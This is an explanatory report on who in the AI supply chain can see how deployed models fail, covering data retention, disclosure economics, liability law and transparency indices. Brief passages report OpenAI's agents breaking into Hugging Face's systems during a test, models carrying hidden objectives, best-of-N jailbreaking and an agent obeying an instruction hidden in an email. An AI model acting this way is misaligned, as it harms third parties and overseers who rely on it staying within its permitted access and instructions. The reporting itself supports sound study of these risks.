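# Who knows how deployed AI models fail: developers, suppliers, deployers and users

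## The parties and what each of them can see

Information asymmetry exists when one party to a transaction knows more than another about something that matters to both. Some companies that build, supply or use AI models know more than others about how a model fails once people rely on it. The company that trained the model has the training data and its own test results. Its customers usually have neither, but they see where the model is used and what happens to people there.

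*Information Flow* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, describes how deployers and developers may each lack information the other has. An employer that screens job applicants with an AI system may need to know whether the people in the training data resemble its own applicants. Developers may lack information about the settings in which others use their systems, and so make inaccurate claims or fail to mention limitations. The report gives the example of an image generator, whose developer cannot address deepfakes at scale without learning how others adapted the generator and what harm followed.

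### The parties

A *developer*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains a model and decides on its release. A *compute supplier* rents out the computers that others use to train or run models. A *host* runs a model for others and answers their requests, so it handles the text that goes in and comes out, which a compute supplier does not have to do. The host may be the developer, a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), or an independent firm.

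An *integrator* builds a product on someone else's model, for example a note-taking app for doctors. EU law calls the integrator a downstream provider. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the product in its own work, such as a hospital or a bank, and the *user* is the person who types the question or reads the answer. An *outside evaluation contractor* tests a model at the developer's invitation, with whatever access the developer grants. *Third parties* are affected by a model they never chose to use, such as a job applicant whose CV a model ranks, or the company Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into during a test in July 2026.

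One firm often fills several of these roles, and sources use different names for them. AWS calls the developer the "provider", while a trade group quoted by NTIA uses "provider" as another name for the deployer.

How much of an AI supply chain a party can see depends on its position in the chain. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) give the example of an app that transcribes and summarises visits to the doctor. One organisation trains the language model. A second fine-tunes it (trains it further on a narrower body of data) with data from two unrelated hospitals, and sells the app. The paper represents such chains as a directed graph, with a node for each model or dataset and an arrow from each component to anything made from it. The owner of a component typically knows its direct suppliers, sometimes their suppliers too, and rarely the whole graph. An owner that can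 see *m* steps up the chain cannot see interactions between components more than *m* steps away.

A firm might fine-tune a model on a dataset without knowing that the dataset derives from material the developer already used to train the model. The product may then be overconfident on that material, and the firm has no reason to watch for this. Hopkins and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not estimate how often it happens.

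### Behavioural hazards, vulnerabilities and misuse

A *behavioural hazard* is a tendency of a model to act in a harmful way. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) gives a hospital example in which a model summarises a doctor's meeting with a patient and includes invented test results. The code has run as its programmers intended, and the doctor has asked for nothing improper.

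A *software vulnerability* is a flaw in the program around the model. For example, an app might let one patient open another's conversation by changing a number in the web address. A programmer can find and correct the faulty line. *Misuse* starts with a person's intention, as when a fraudster uses a chatbot to write messages in the name of the hospital's billing office.

The categories sometimes overlap, since someone who talks a chatbot into revealing patient records is misusing it by exploiting a weakness in its behaviour. This can make it hard for practitioners to report a problem. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Some workshop participants did not know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a security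 vulnerability. The study does not measure how common each problem is.

A single case does not establish a tendency. A doctor who catches an invented test result knows that the model erred once, but finding out whether it errs in one summary in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand requires examining many summaries. How serious a given rate is depends on the use. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) compares a summary of a film review for private reading with a summary of a legal contract. A low rate of false statements may be tolerable in the film summary but dangerous in the contract summary. Judging the hazard therefore requires both the error rate, which the developer may know, and the stakes of the use, which the deployer may know.

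### Who sees what

The table shows what each party can usually see. Contracts can change individual entries, and so can publishing a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone can run a model with published weights, called an *open-weight model*, without the developer seeing how they use it.

| Party | Training data and weights | Internal test results | Prompts and answers across all customers | Setting of use | Outcome for the person affected |
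|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Both | Yes | On services it runs itself, if it keeps them | What customers report or prompts reveal | Rarely |
| Compute supplier | Weights may sit on its machines, usually closed to it | No | No, unless it is also the host | No | No |
| Host other than the developer | Runs the weights; lacks the training data | What the developer publishes or shares | For models it runs, if it keeps them | In part, from prompts | Rarely |
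| Integrator | Its own fine-tuning data; weights if open | What the developer publishes or shares | Its own product only | In part | Through complaints |
| Deployer | Weights if open | What its suppliers pass on | Its own only, if it logs them | Yes | Often |
| User | Weights if open | Published results | Own conversations | Yes | Often, in their own case |
| Outside evaluation contractor | What the developer grants | What the developer grants | Seldom | No | No |
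| Third party | Weights if open | Published results | No | Often unaware of the model | Yes, in their own case |

Developers have good information in some areas but little about how others use their models. Rao and colleagues cite an earlier finding that developers learn about this use only if a deployer monitors it, or hears about it from its own customer, and then passes the information on.

An outside contractor's ability to find failures depends mainly on how much access it has. In one exercise that Rao and colleagues describe, teams had to find an objective hidden in a model. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. A contractor with only a chat window can therefore miss something that a developer's own staff could find.

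Deployers may also be unaware of some AI use within their own organisations. Employees put work questions to chatbots through personal accounts, which workshop participants named as an obstacle to monitoring. Sheh and Geappen give the example of a tablet used for patient records, where a routine update adds an AI-based predictive keyboard without the person typing noticing. They consider end-users the most exposed to risk and the least informed about it. People who are affected by an AI system but don't use it may be in an even worse position. They can suffer the outcome without knowing that AI was involved, which, as NTIA points out, makes it harder for them to assert their rights or seek redress.

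### One chatbot by three routes

Suppose a US hospital offers a chatbot that summarizes the notes from a patient's visit and answers the patient's questions. The chatbot gives a patient a potassium level that no laboratory measured. Who has a record of that answer depends on how the hospital accesses the model.

**The developer's own service.** The hospital's software sends each request to Anthropic through its API, the channel by which one program calls another. Under *API and data retention*, Anthropic's terms as of November 2026, the company does not keep prompts and answers by default. The exception is its Covered Models, a group of its most capable models (Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and their successors), whose conversations it keeps for 30 days. If its automated safety systems flag a conversation, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years. The special terms for health data add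 encryption, access controls and audit logs, but they do not override this or require immediate deletion.

With an ordinary Claude model, then, Anthropic probably has no record of the potassium answer, and the hospital has one only if its own software saved it. With a Covered Model, Anthropic keeps a copy for a month. Anthropic can also learn of the fault through a complaint, and it keeps data submitted with feedback and bug reports for five years, according to the company's *How long do you store my organization's data?*

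OpenAI, by contrast, keeps abuse-monitoring logs by default for up to 30 days. These may include prompts and answers, and a customer needs OpenAI's approval to have content left out. Logging also depends on the task. If the hospital sends OpenAI a recording of the visit to transcribe, OpenAI keeps no such log, but it does keep one when asked to summarise the transcript. The same error could therefore be logged by one developer but not another, and OpenAI could have a log of the summary without the recording behind it.

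**A cloud company's marketplace.** The hospital now calls the same Claude model through Amazon Bedrock, the service on which AWS offers models from many developers. According to AWS's *Data protection*, a developer delivers its model to AWS, which copies the software into accounts that its own Bedrock staff operate. The developer cannot enter those accounts, so it does not see the logs, prompts or answers.

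What AWS keeps depends on the model. According to the November 2026 version of AWS's *Data retention*, AWS does not retain traffic to Claude Opus 4.8. It keeps traffic to Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days, and its staff may review it, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. Anthropic does not receive the content. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps only traffic that an automated classifier has flagged, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. On this route, AWS might be able to notice the invented potassium level, but Anthropic would learn of it only if someone reported it.

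These arrangements can change within months. When Fable 5 came to Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to accept a setting that sent their prompts and answers to Anthropic for 30 days, with human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). The June edition of AWS's *Data retention* contained the same requirement. By November, AWS had labelled the setting a legacy option and no longer shared content with developers.

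The name of the cloud company is also not enough to identify who handles the data. AWS customers can also buy a separate product, Claude Platform on AWS, in which Anthropic handles the data under the same retention policy as on its own API. Google Cloud likewise has one version that Anthropic manages and one that Google manages. Two hospitals that both describe their chatbot as "Claude on AWS" may therefore have their records with different companies. However, Anthropic does not offer its health-data terms on Claude Platform on AWS, which narrows the choice for US hospitals.

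**The hospital's own machines.** On the third route, the hospital downloads an open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and runs it on its own servers. The hospital is then both host and deployer, and also the integrator if its staff built the chatbot. Prompts and answers can stay on those servers, and the hospital decides whether to log them. OpenAI still has the training data and its internal tests, but it receives no record of the conversation and may not know that the hospital uses the model.

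The hospital's staff can inspect the weights, test the model as often as they like and keep the same version running for years. Developers usually do not disclose training data, as Piorkowski and colleagues note, so the staff will rarely have it. They may therefore find that the model invents laboratory values but not be able to tell why. If they do not report the fault, a second hospital with the same model has to discover it independently.

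### Holding a record and noticing a fault

On the first two routes, a company may have the potassium answer stored and still not know that anything went wrong. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that by default none of its personnel can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers gets access in limited circumstances, for example after an automated flag, and a log records each instance. For some customers, OpenAI stores content in encrypted logs and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise.

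Anthropic says it keeps these records to detect misuse, including attacks that show only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. AWS also says its purpose is to detect abuse. An invented potassium level, however, breaks no usage policy and looks exactly like a real one. To recognise it, somebody has to compare the answer with the laboratory's results, which the hospital has and the model's host normally does not. A host that searched for such errors across many hospitals could perhaps find a pattern that no single hospital would see, but a filter for misuse is poorly suited to finding it.

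The hospital may not be allowed to pass on what it finds, because activity logs can contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. Rao and colleagues take this obstacle from the literature.

A party's *detection lag* is the time between a model's harmful act and the party noticing it. The longer the lag, the more likely it is that records of the act have been deleted. If the patient's doctor discovers the false value six weeks after the conversation, a host that deletes unflagged records after 30 days no longer has the text, and the hospital must rely on its own log. On Bedrock that log may not exist, because customers' logging of prompts and answers is off until they switch it on, according to Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · AI Practitioner*, a set of study notes on a personal blog.

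## Theory: why the knowledge gathers in one place and why it may stay there

### Pooling

Suppose a model invents a laboratory value in one conversation out of 100,000, and every conversation carries the same independent risk. A hospital with 10,000 conversations a month has about a 9.5% chance of encountering the failure at least once each month (1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000). A developer with 100 million conversations a month can expect 1,000 cases a month.

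The gap is even wider for estimating the failure rate. Two or more cases in one month might make the hospital's staff suspect a pattern, but the chance of their seeing that many is about 0.5%. To be 95% confident that the failure occurs less than once in 100,000 conversations, somebody has to examine about 300,000 conversations without finding a case. The hospital needs two and a half years to collect that many conversations, and the developer needs about two hours.

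These figures assume that whoever holds the conversations can recognise the failure in them. If *r* is the probability that a case is recognisable from the text, the developer can expect 1,000 × *r* recognisable cases a month. *r* may be close to 1 when the model contradicts a laboratory result in the prompt, but close to zero when the harm shows only in the patient's later treatment. In that situation the developer may recognise none of its 1,000 cases, while the hospital might recognise the single case it meets because it has the treatment records.

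Even with a high *r*, the developer has to search the conversations for failures. Staff who read 10,000 of them at random have the same 9.5% chance of seeing a case as the hospital. An automated filter can read everything, but if it wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, it produces about 100,000 false alarms along with the real cases.

Pooling also helps less when a failure depends on the setting. Suppose one hospital's software cuts off long notes, and the model fills the gap with invented values once in 1,000 conversations. With 10,000 conversations a month, the hospital has about ten cases. The developer has the same ten cases among 100 million conversations, where they are easy to miss. The developer's advantage is greatest for failures that are rare but occur in every setting and are visible in the text.

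### A market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives a reason to doubt that the market rewards a developer for fixing a fault it knows more about than its customers do. In the paper's example, buyers of used cars can't tell good cars from bad ones, although the owners can, so both sell at the same price. Owners of good cars tend to keep them, which lowers the average quality on offer. Buyers then pay less, and more owners withdraw their cars.

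In Akerlof's numerical version, car quality *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at *x* and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. The average car on the market then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, which is less than the price. The average car is also worth less than the price at every other price, so no cars are sold.

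If customers can't see how often each model invents facts, they will pay a careful developer no more than a careless one for otherwise similar models. Akerlof points out that in such markets the return on good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group. A developer that spends heavily on removing rare failures might improve the reputation of AI models in general but recover little of the cost.

The AI market has not collapsed like the used-car market in the example. Customers can judge much of what they pay for, such as speed and the quality of ordinary answers. The lemons argument applies to the qualities they cannot judge, including rare failures.

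*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how users behave in such a market. Its 330 participants each made 30 decisions about skin lesions, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some participants saw no information about the systems. Others saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons.

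Without labels, participants who used the AI systems picked lemons about as often as chance would predict. They learned little over the 30 rounds, although they got feedback after each decision. A correct answer paid 30 coins. With labels, participants earned about 36 more coins per ten decisions when three systems were lemons and 24 more when six were. With nine lemons, the gain was only 8 coins, which could be due to chance. Another group had full information about a market with nine lemons, so they could identify the one good system with certainty, but they let it make only 58% of the decisions.

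Incomplete information can therefore help users avoid bad systems, at least until bad systems dominate. The experiment doesn't show whether sellers would provide the information, because the researchers set the labels themselves and held prices fixed. A system that gives the wrong answer 85% of the time is also much easier to notice than one that fails once in 100,000 conversations, so learning about rare failures from experience may be harder for users in real markets than it was in the experiment.

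### Why silence might give a seller away

Akerlof's sellers cannot prove that their cars are good. If they could, the outcome could be very different. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may not lie but may say as little as it likes. If it says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". Likewise, buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". The seller therefore does best by stating the true number. Economists call this *unravelling*, and Milgrom made a similar argument in the same year.

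In AI, the developer whose model invents laboratory values least often would publish its rate to set itself apart. The next best would follow so that customers didn't group it with the rest, and so on down to the worst developer. Customers could work out that developer's quality from its silence, so they would need no disclosure law.

The argument assumes that disclosure is free, that buyers can verify it, and that they know the seller has the information. For qualities that are too costly to describe or check, Grossman considers warranties against an event that anyone can observe, such as a car breaking down. Buyers can then treat a partial warranty as a sign of poor quality.

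Microsoft has offered something similar for copyright, promising to protect paying customers against lawsuits over material that its AI software generates. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) suggests that this promise may commit Microsoft to investing more in avoiding infringement. A warranty against invented laboratory values would be harder to enforce, because somebody would first have to discover that a value was false.

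### When the developer may know nothing

Dye's 1985 model drops the condition that buyers know the seller has the information. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) includes this model as a special case of a general theory of disclosure.

Suppose a model's quality *x* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With probability *p*, the developer has tested the model and knows *x*. An informed developer can prove *x* at no cost, but an uninformed one cannot prove its ignorance. Customers who hear nothing therefore can't tell whether the developer doesn't know *x* or is hiding it.

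An informed developer discloses *x* if it is at least as high as the quality customers would otherwise assume. Call this threshold *t*. Silent developers are then a mixture. A share 1 − *p* of all developers are uninformed, with an average quality of 1/2. A share *pt* are informed but have a quality below *t*, with an average of *t*/2. Customers' estimate for a silent developer is the average over this mixture, and it must equal *t*:

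*t* = [(1 − *p*)/2 + *pt*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*]

Solving for the threshold gives:

*t* = (√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)) / *p*

| Probability *p* that a developer is informed | Threshold *t* below which informed developers stay silent | Share of all developers that conceal a result | Share of silent developers that conceal a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 25% | 50% |
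| 0.9 | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

An informed developer can hide any quality below 0.41 when *p* = 0.5, but only quality below 0.24 when *p* = 0.9, because customers then suspect that a silent developer has something to hide. In general, for a fixed threshold, silence is more likely to reflect concealment when the sender is more likely to be informed (*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, 2026).

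A duty to test and keep records therefore makes it harder for a developer to stay silent, but only if customers know about the duty. Otherwise, their opinion of a silent developer doesn't change. Without records, a developer can still claim that it never looked. Laws on documentation and incident reporting could make silence harder in this way.

A weak duty may increase concealment, however. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the share of all developers that conceal a result grows from 21% to 25%, because more developers have a result to conceal. The share falls only once *p* exceeds 0.75. The model also treats *p* as fixed, but a developer that can choose whether to test might prefer not to look for a fault that it would then have to explain.

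Even when everyone knows that the developer has tested (*p* = 1), it may stay silent if disclosure is costly. If disclosure costs the developer an amount *c*, the threshold becomes 2*c*, so a developer that loses 0.1 by disclosing stays silent below 0.2. Bertomeu and colleagues show that costs don't always prevent full disclosure, for example when very bad outcomes are common enough. They also fitted their model to companies' earnings forecasts and found that many companies volunteer bad news, which simpler models rule out. They explain this by disclosure costs that vary between companies and that outsiders can't observe. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that publishes unflattering test results may have low disclosure costs, so its openness is little evidence of what other developers withhold.

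### Do the conditions hold for AI models?

Verification is the hardest of Grossman's conditions to meet here. A buyer can count apples, but to check a claim that a model invents laboratory values once in 100,000 summaries, a hospital would need hundreds of thousands of summaries and the correct results for each. Even then, the rate might differ in another hospital. Outsiders can run an open-weight model as often as they like, but they still need the correct answers. Grossman excludes claims too vague to check, such as a doctor's claim to be the best in the world. A developer's claim that its model is safe is also too vague to check.

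Customers know that large developers test their models, but they usually don't know whether a developer tested for a particular failure in a particular use. In Dye's model, *p* may be close to 1 for a well-known hazard, such as help with making weapons, and much lower for invented potassium levels. A developer can therefore publish a long report and omit what matters most to a hospital without arousing suspicion.

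Buyers also have to be sceptical when sellers disclose nothing. Reviewing earlier research, Erlei and colleagues note that unravelling is often incomplete because sellers disclose selectively, bury bad results or make them hard to understand. When nutrition labels were voluntary, for example, sellers of worse products often didn't use them, while sellers of better ones did. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adds that fluent and confident answers can hide a chatbot's errors. A user who hasn't noticed any errors has little reason to ask how often they occur.

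Some of the people at risk are not buyers. When a model ranks job applicants' CVs, the applicants pay the developer nothing, so their suspicions don't affect the price.

### Reasons for silence, and some replies

Developers have several reasons not to disclose, some better than others. One is that disclosure could help attackers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that details of safeguards, and of how developers test them, could expose security weaknesses. Developers may also hold back test results because the results make their safeguards look inadequate. Outsiders often cannot tell which motive applies.

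How much a warning helps attackers depends on the fault. Publishing a working jailbreak gives them instructions for misuse, but a notice that a model sometimes invents potassium levels is almost useless to them, and a doctor can act on it immediately. The security argument for withholding warnings is therefore much weaker for behavioural hazards that arise without an attacker.

*Tiered disclosure* gives different audiences different amounts of sensitive detail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants supported sharing general insights widely and keeping detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. A hospital would probably receive only the general version, which might not be specific enough to act on.

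Developers also want to protect trade secrets. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study with funding from Microsoft, considers commercial confidentiality the most likely reason that knowledge of risks stays inside individual firms. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) proposes audits as a compromise, since an independent auditor can assess a system without exposing its technology to the public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses giving developers a limited time to correct factual errors and request redactions, while the evaluators keep editorial control. Limiting what evaluators publish might make developers more willing to give them access, but it also leaves deployers with less information.

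Liability also deters reporting, because a written warning shows that the developer knew about a fault, and an injured person may use it in court. The workshop participants suggested safe harbours, which protect a company from some of the legal consequences of reporting. If a safe harbour covered the harm as well as the report, the developer would have less reason to fix the fault. A narrower rule could keep the report out of court but let victims prove their case with other evidence.

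The first developer to publish a failure rate may look worse than a rival that has measured nothing. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively in model cards, the documents that describe a model's uses and limits. It argues that this is harder if the card has to agree with the developer's usage policy and licence, and it recommends outside audits and shared benchmarks. Requiring every developer to run the same test would address the risk to reputation more directly, because no developer would look worse just for having measured its failures.

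### Who pays for a failure

A developer's interest in finding failures also depends on who bears the cost of those failures. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a developer that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety and then bargains with each firm over a fee. The firms then add their own safety training and compete for customers. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the travel agency bears the cost.

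The developer in this model benefits from safety only through its fees, which capture only part of the benefit, so it may spend less on safety than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. Competition generally leads the travel agencies to spend more than would maximise the industry's profit. Minimum safety standards raise spending, but strict ones reduce profits and might drive the developer out of the market. The model covers everyday errors that more training data can reduce, and excludes catastrophes. Its firms can see how much the developer has spent, so underinvestment can occur even without secrecy.

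De Chiara and colleagues study a case in which the user cannot see how much the developer has invested in accuracy. The user is a professional, such as a doctor, who can pay to check the AI's answer but catches a false one only some of the time. If the professional is liable for harm to others, he has good reason to check, but the developer has no reason to invest. If the developer is liable, it invests more, but the professional may check less.

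In the model by De Chiara and colleagues, holding the professional liable is preferable only when his checks are critical. Once the technology is accurate enough to make checks unnecessary, holding the developer liable works better. Progress can also backfire if it leads professionals to stop checking too early. De Chiara and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Hay and Spier, who found that making users alone liable can be enough if they can afford to pay and a manufacturer's investment in safety is publicly visible. The case for developer liability in the newer model thus comes largely from users' inability to see that investment.

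### The duty to warn

Tort law, which covers compensation for harm outside contracts, can require a seller to disclose a danger even if the market doesn't reward disclosure. US courts often draw on the Restatements, summaries of case law by the American Law Institute. Under the 1998 Restatement on products liability, a product is defective if reasonable warnings could have reduced its foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without them.

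The duty to warn can continue after sale, although some states don't recognise this. Under the Restatement, it applies when the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, can identify people who are probably unaware of it, and can reach them with a warning they can act on. The risk must also be great enough to justify the effort.

A developer that runs its own model could meet these conditions fairly easily, since it has contact details for its customers. The developer of an open-weight model may not know who the users are. Hosted models also make it harder to distinguish warnings before sale from warnings after sale, because the developer generates a new answer to each request and can change the model at any time.

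Ignorance protects a developer less when the law also counts what it "should know". In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and to a duty to test their products. It is unsettled how many uses of a general-purpose model a developer would have to test under such a standard. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Selbst, who argues that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable or transparent. But a developer that has measured a failure rate can foresee that some users will encounter the failure, even if it can't predict which ones.

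Developers might also argue that they supply only a component. Under the Restatement, a component supplier is liable if the component is defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. It is unclear when a general-purpose model is defective in itself, since the same error rate can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. A developer that helps a medical software company fine-tune the developer's model might count as participating in the integration.

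In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that claims could proceed against Google as the alleged supplier of a component of the Character.AI chatbot. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling didn't establish that Google was responsible. Proving which component caused a harm may be difficult. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI supply chains lack the modularity and redundancy that help other industries isolate a faulty part, and that firms often document little about how they depend on one another.

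A supplier can sometimes meet its duty to warn by warning an informed intermediary. Drug makers generally warn the prescribing doctor, who can weigh the risks for each patient. For other products, a supplier may be able to rely on a knowledgeable purchaser to pass the warning on. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the California Supreme Court required that the supplier actually and reasonably rely on the purchaser to pass it on.

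It is uncertain how courts will apply these doctrines to AI. A hospital has medical expertise, but it may know little about a model's failures beyond what the developer tells it. A developer that kept a failure rate to itself would struggle to argue that the hospital was an informed intermediary. When a chatbot answers a patient directly, there may be no doctor to pass on a warning.

US courts have also not settled whether an AI model is a product. De Chiara and colleagues add that it is unclear whether Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from liability for other people's content, protects a company whose model generates a false statement. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software and AI systems as products and applies strict liability, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the producer was negligent. Product liability mainly covers injury and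 property damage, so a company that loses money because a model summarised a contract wrongly will usually have to rely on its own contract with the supplier.

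## What customers are told, and what they say they know

A firm that wants to build on a model, or buy a product that contains one, can read what the supplier publishes about it. The firm may also receive documents that outsiders don't see, and it has to accept a contract. Researchers know most about the published material because they can collect it without permission.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

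*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Each indicator gives a developer a point for making a particular piece of information public, such as which outside parties tested the model for risks. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time.

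The average score was 41, compared with 58 a year earlier. Some companies withdrew information. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. However, the test also became harder, with only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, and the index added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which all scored below average. The drop may therefore overstate how much less developers disclose.

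The table gives eight developers' total scores and the share of points each earned in three areas. The researchers scored each company's flagship model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Newer models have since replaced most of them.

| Developer | Total score out of 100 | Risks | Mitigations in the model | Usage data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
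| Writer | 72 | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 46 (43 in one passage) | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Google | 41 | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| Amazon | 39 | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 60% | 80% | 20% |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 41 | 32% | 37% | 25% |

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and only IBM published what others would need to repeat its risk tests. Eight companies listed the safeguards they had trained into the model, but only three gave evidence of how well those safeguards work. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help sell a model, whereas risk results could expose the company to lawsuits. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also notes that developers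 of frontier models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks.

Developers disclosed even less about how people use their models. None published detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, said they lack important information from deployers about how much customers use their models and for what.

### What a high score means for a customer

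Writer's total score is twice OpenAI's, even though OpenAI disclosed more about risks and mitigations. This is because OpenAI earned almost no points on the 34 of 100 indicators that cover the resources behind a model, including its training data, its cost and the water its training consumed. A hospital that chose a developer by total score could end up with the one that publishes less about failures.

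A point also doesn't always mean that the developer knows the answer. For some indicators, Wan and colleagues give credit to a developer that admits it lacks the information and names the party that has it, so Writer's full marks for usage data may partly reflect such admissions. This is a reasonable way to score honesty, but customers can't infer from such a score that the developer monitors how its models behave in use.

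The indicators are also too general to show whether a developer looked for a particular failure. A developer could probably earn every point for risks without checking whether its model invents potassium levels.

Companies that put effort into the index score higher. After the researchers sent out their first scores, companies corrected or added to their disclosures, and the average score rose by almost ten points. Ten of the 23 companies the researchers contacted don't appear in the index. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined to take part, and one company argued that this kind of transparency isn't appropriate for a business that serves enterprises.

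A low score doesn't prove that customers are badly informed, because the index counts only public information. A bank, for example, may get test results under a confidentiality agreement. The index doesn't include a survey of what deployers know, which would be needed to find out whether they are better informed when a developer scores higher.

It found that all 13 companies publish a log of changes to their models, but six, including Amazon and Meta, have no published protocol for numbering and retiring versions. An integrator using a model from one of those six may find it hard to tell whether the version it tested in March is the one its customers are using in June.

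### The AI Agent Index

Integrators often add a lot to a model before anyone uses it. An *AI agent*, for example, combines a model with tools such as a web browser or access to a company's customer database, so that it can carry out tasks with little supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. It has 45 fields of information for each agent and gives no overall score.

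Eight of those fields concern safety, which makes 240 across all 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of them. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and nothing on third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had a system card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

A system card for the underlying model is an incomplete substitute for one for the agent, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, its memory and how much it may do without approval. A model that summarises emails correctly in a chat window might still follow an instruction an attacker has hidden in one, and the consequences are worse if it can also send replies. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents about the model alone may falsely reassure buyers and regulators.

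Enterprise agents, which companies buy for their own work, had the least safety documentation, with 66% of safety fields empty, compared with 44% for chat products. The three highest scorers in the transparency index for developers all sell mainly to businesses, but that index covers a different layer of the supply chain. A developer such as IBM may document its model well, while a software company that puts somebody else's model into an office product documents mostly data security and compliance with standards.

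Businesses use HubSpot's Breeze, for example, to build agents for sales and support. HubSpot reports that an outside firm tested Breeze for security holes, but it doesn't publish the method or the results. The customer decides which actions need approval, and an agent that starts automatically can run without approval. HubSpot cannot foresee every use of Breeze, and its customers have no way to inspect how the underlying model behaves.

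These figures cover only what companies publish. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents, and a company may well have privately done work that they marked "none found." They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

People who deal with an agent may know less than the business that deploys it. For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI. Enterprise platforms generally leave this disclosure to the deployer.

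### From the system card to the customer

In principle, system cards are a good way to tell integrators about known failures. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers use them to report identified risks to integrators, users and regulators. It would let a developer leave a security vulnerability out of the public version, especially if auditors or an information-sharing body can see the details. It also proposes assigning each risk-management task to the party with substantially better information or ability to act, which for failures in the model itself will often be the developer.

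A failure in Claude 4 shows how much information can fail to reach customers. According to *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), which cites Anthropic's technical report, Anthropic inadvertently trained the initial version of Claude 4 on false material that Claude 3 had generated, and Claude 4 then produced the same falsehoods. An integrator that knew this could test for those falsehoods, and would also want to know whether the version on sale still produces any of them.

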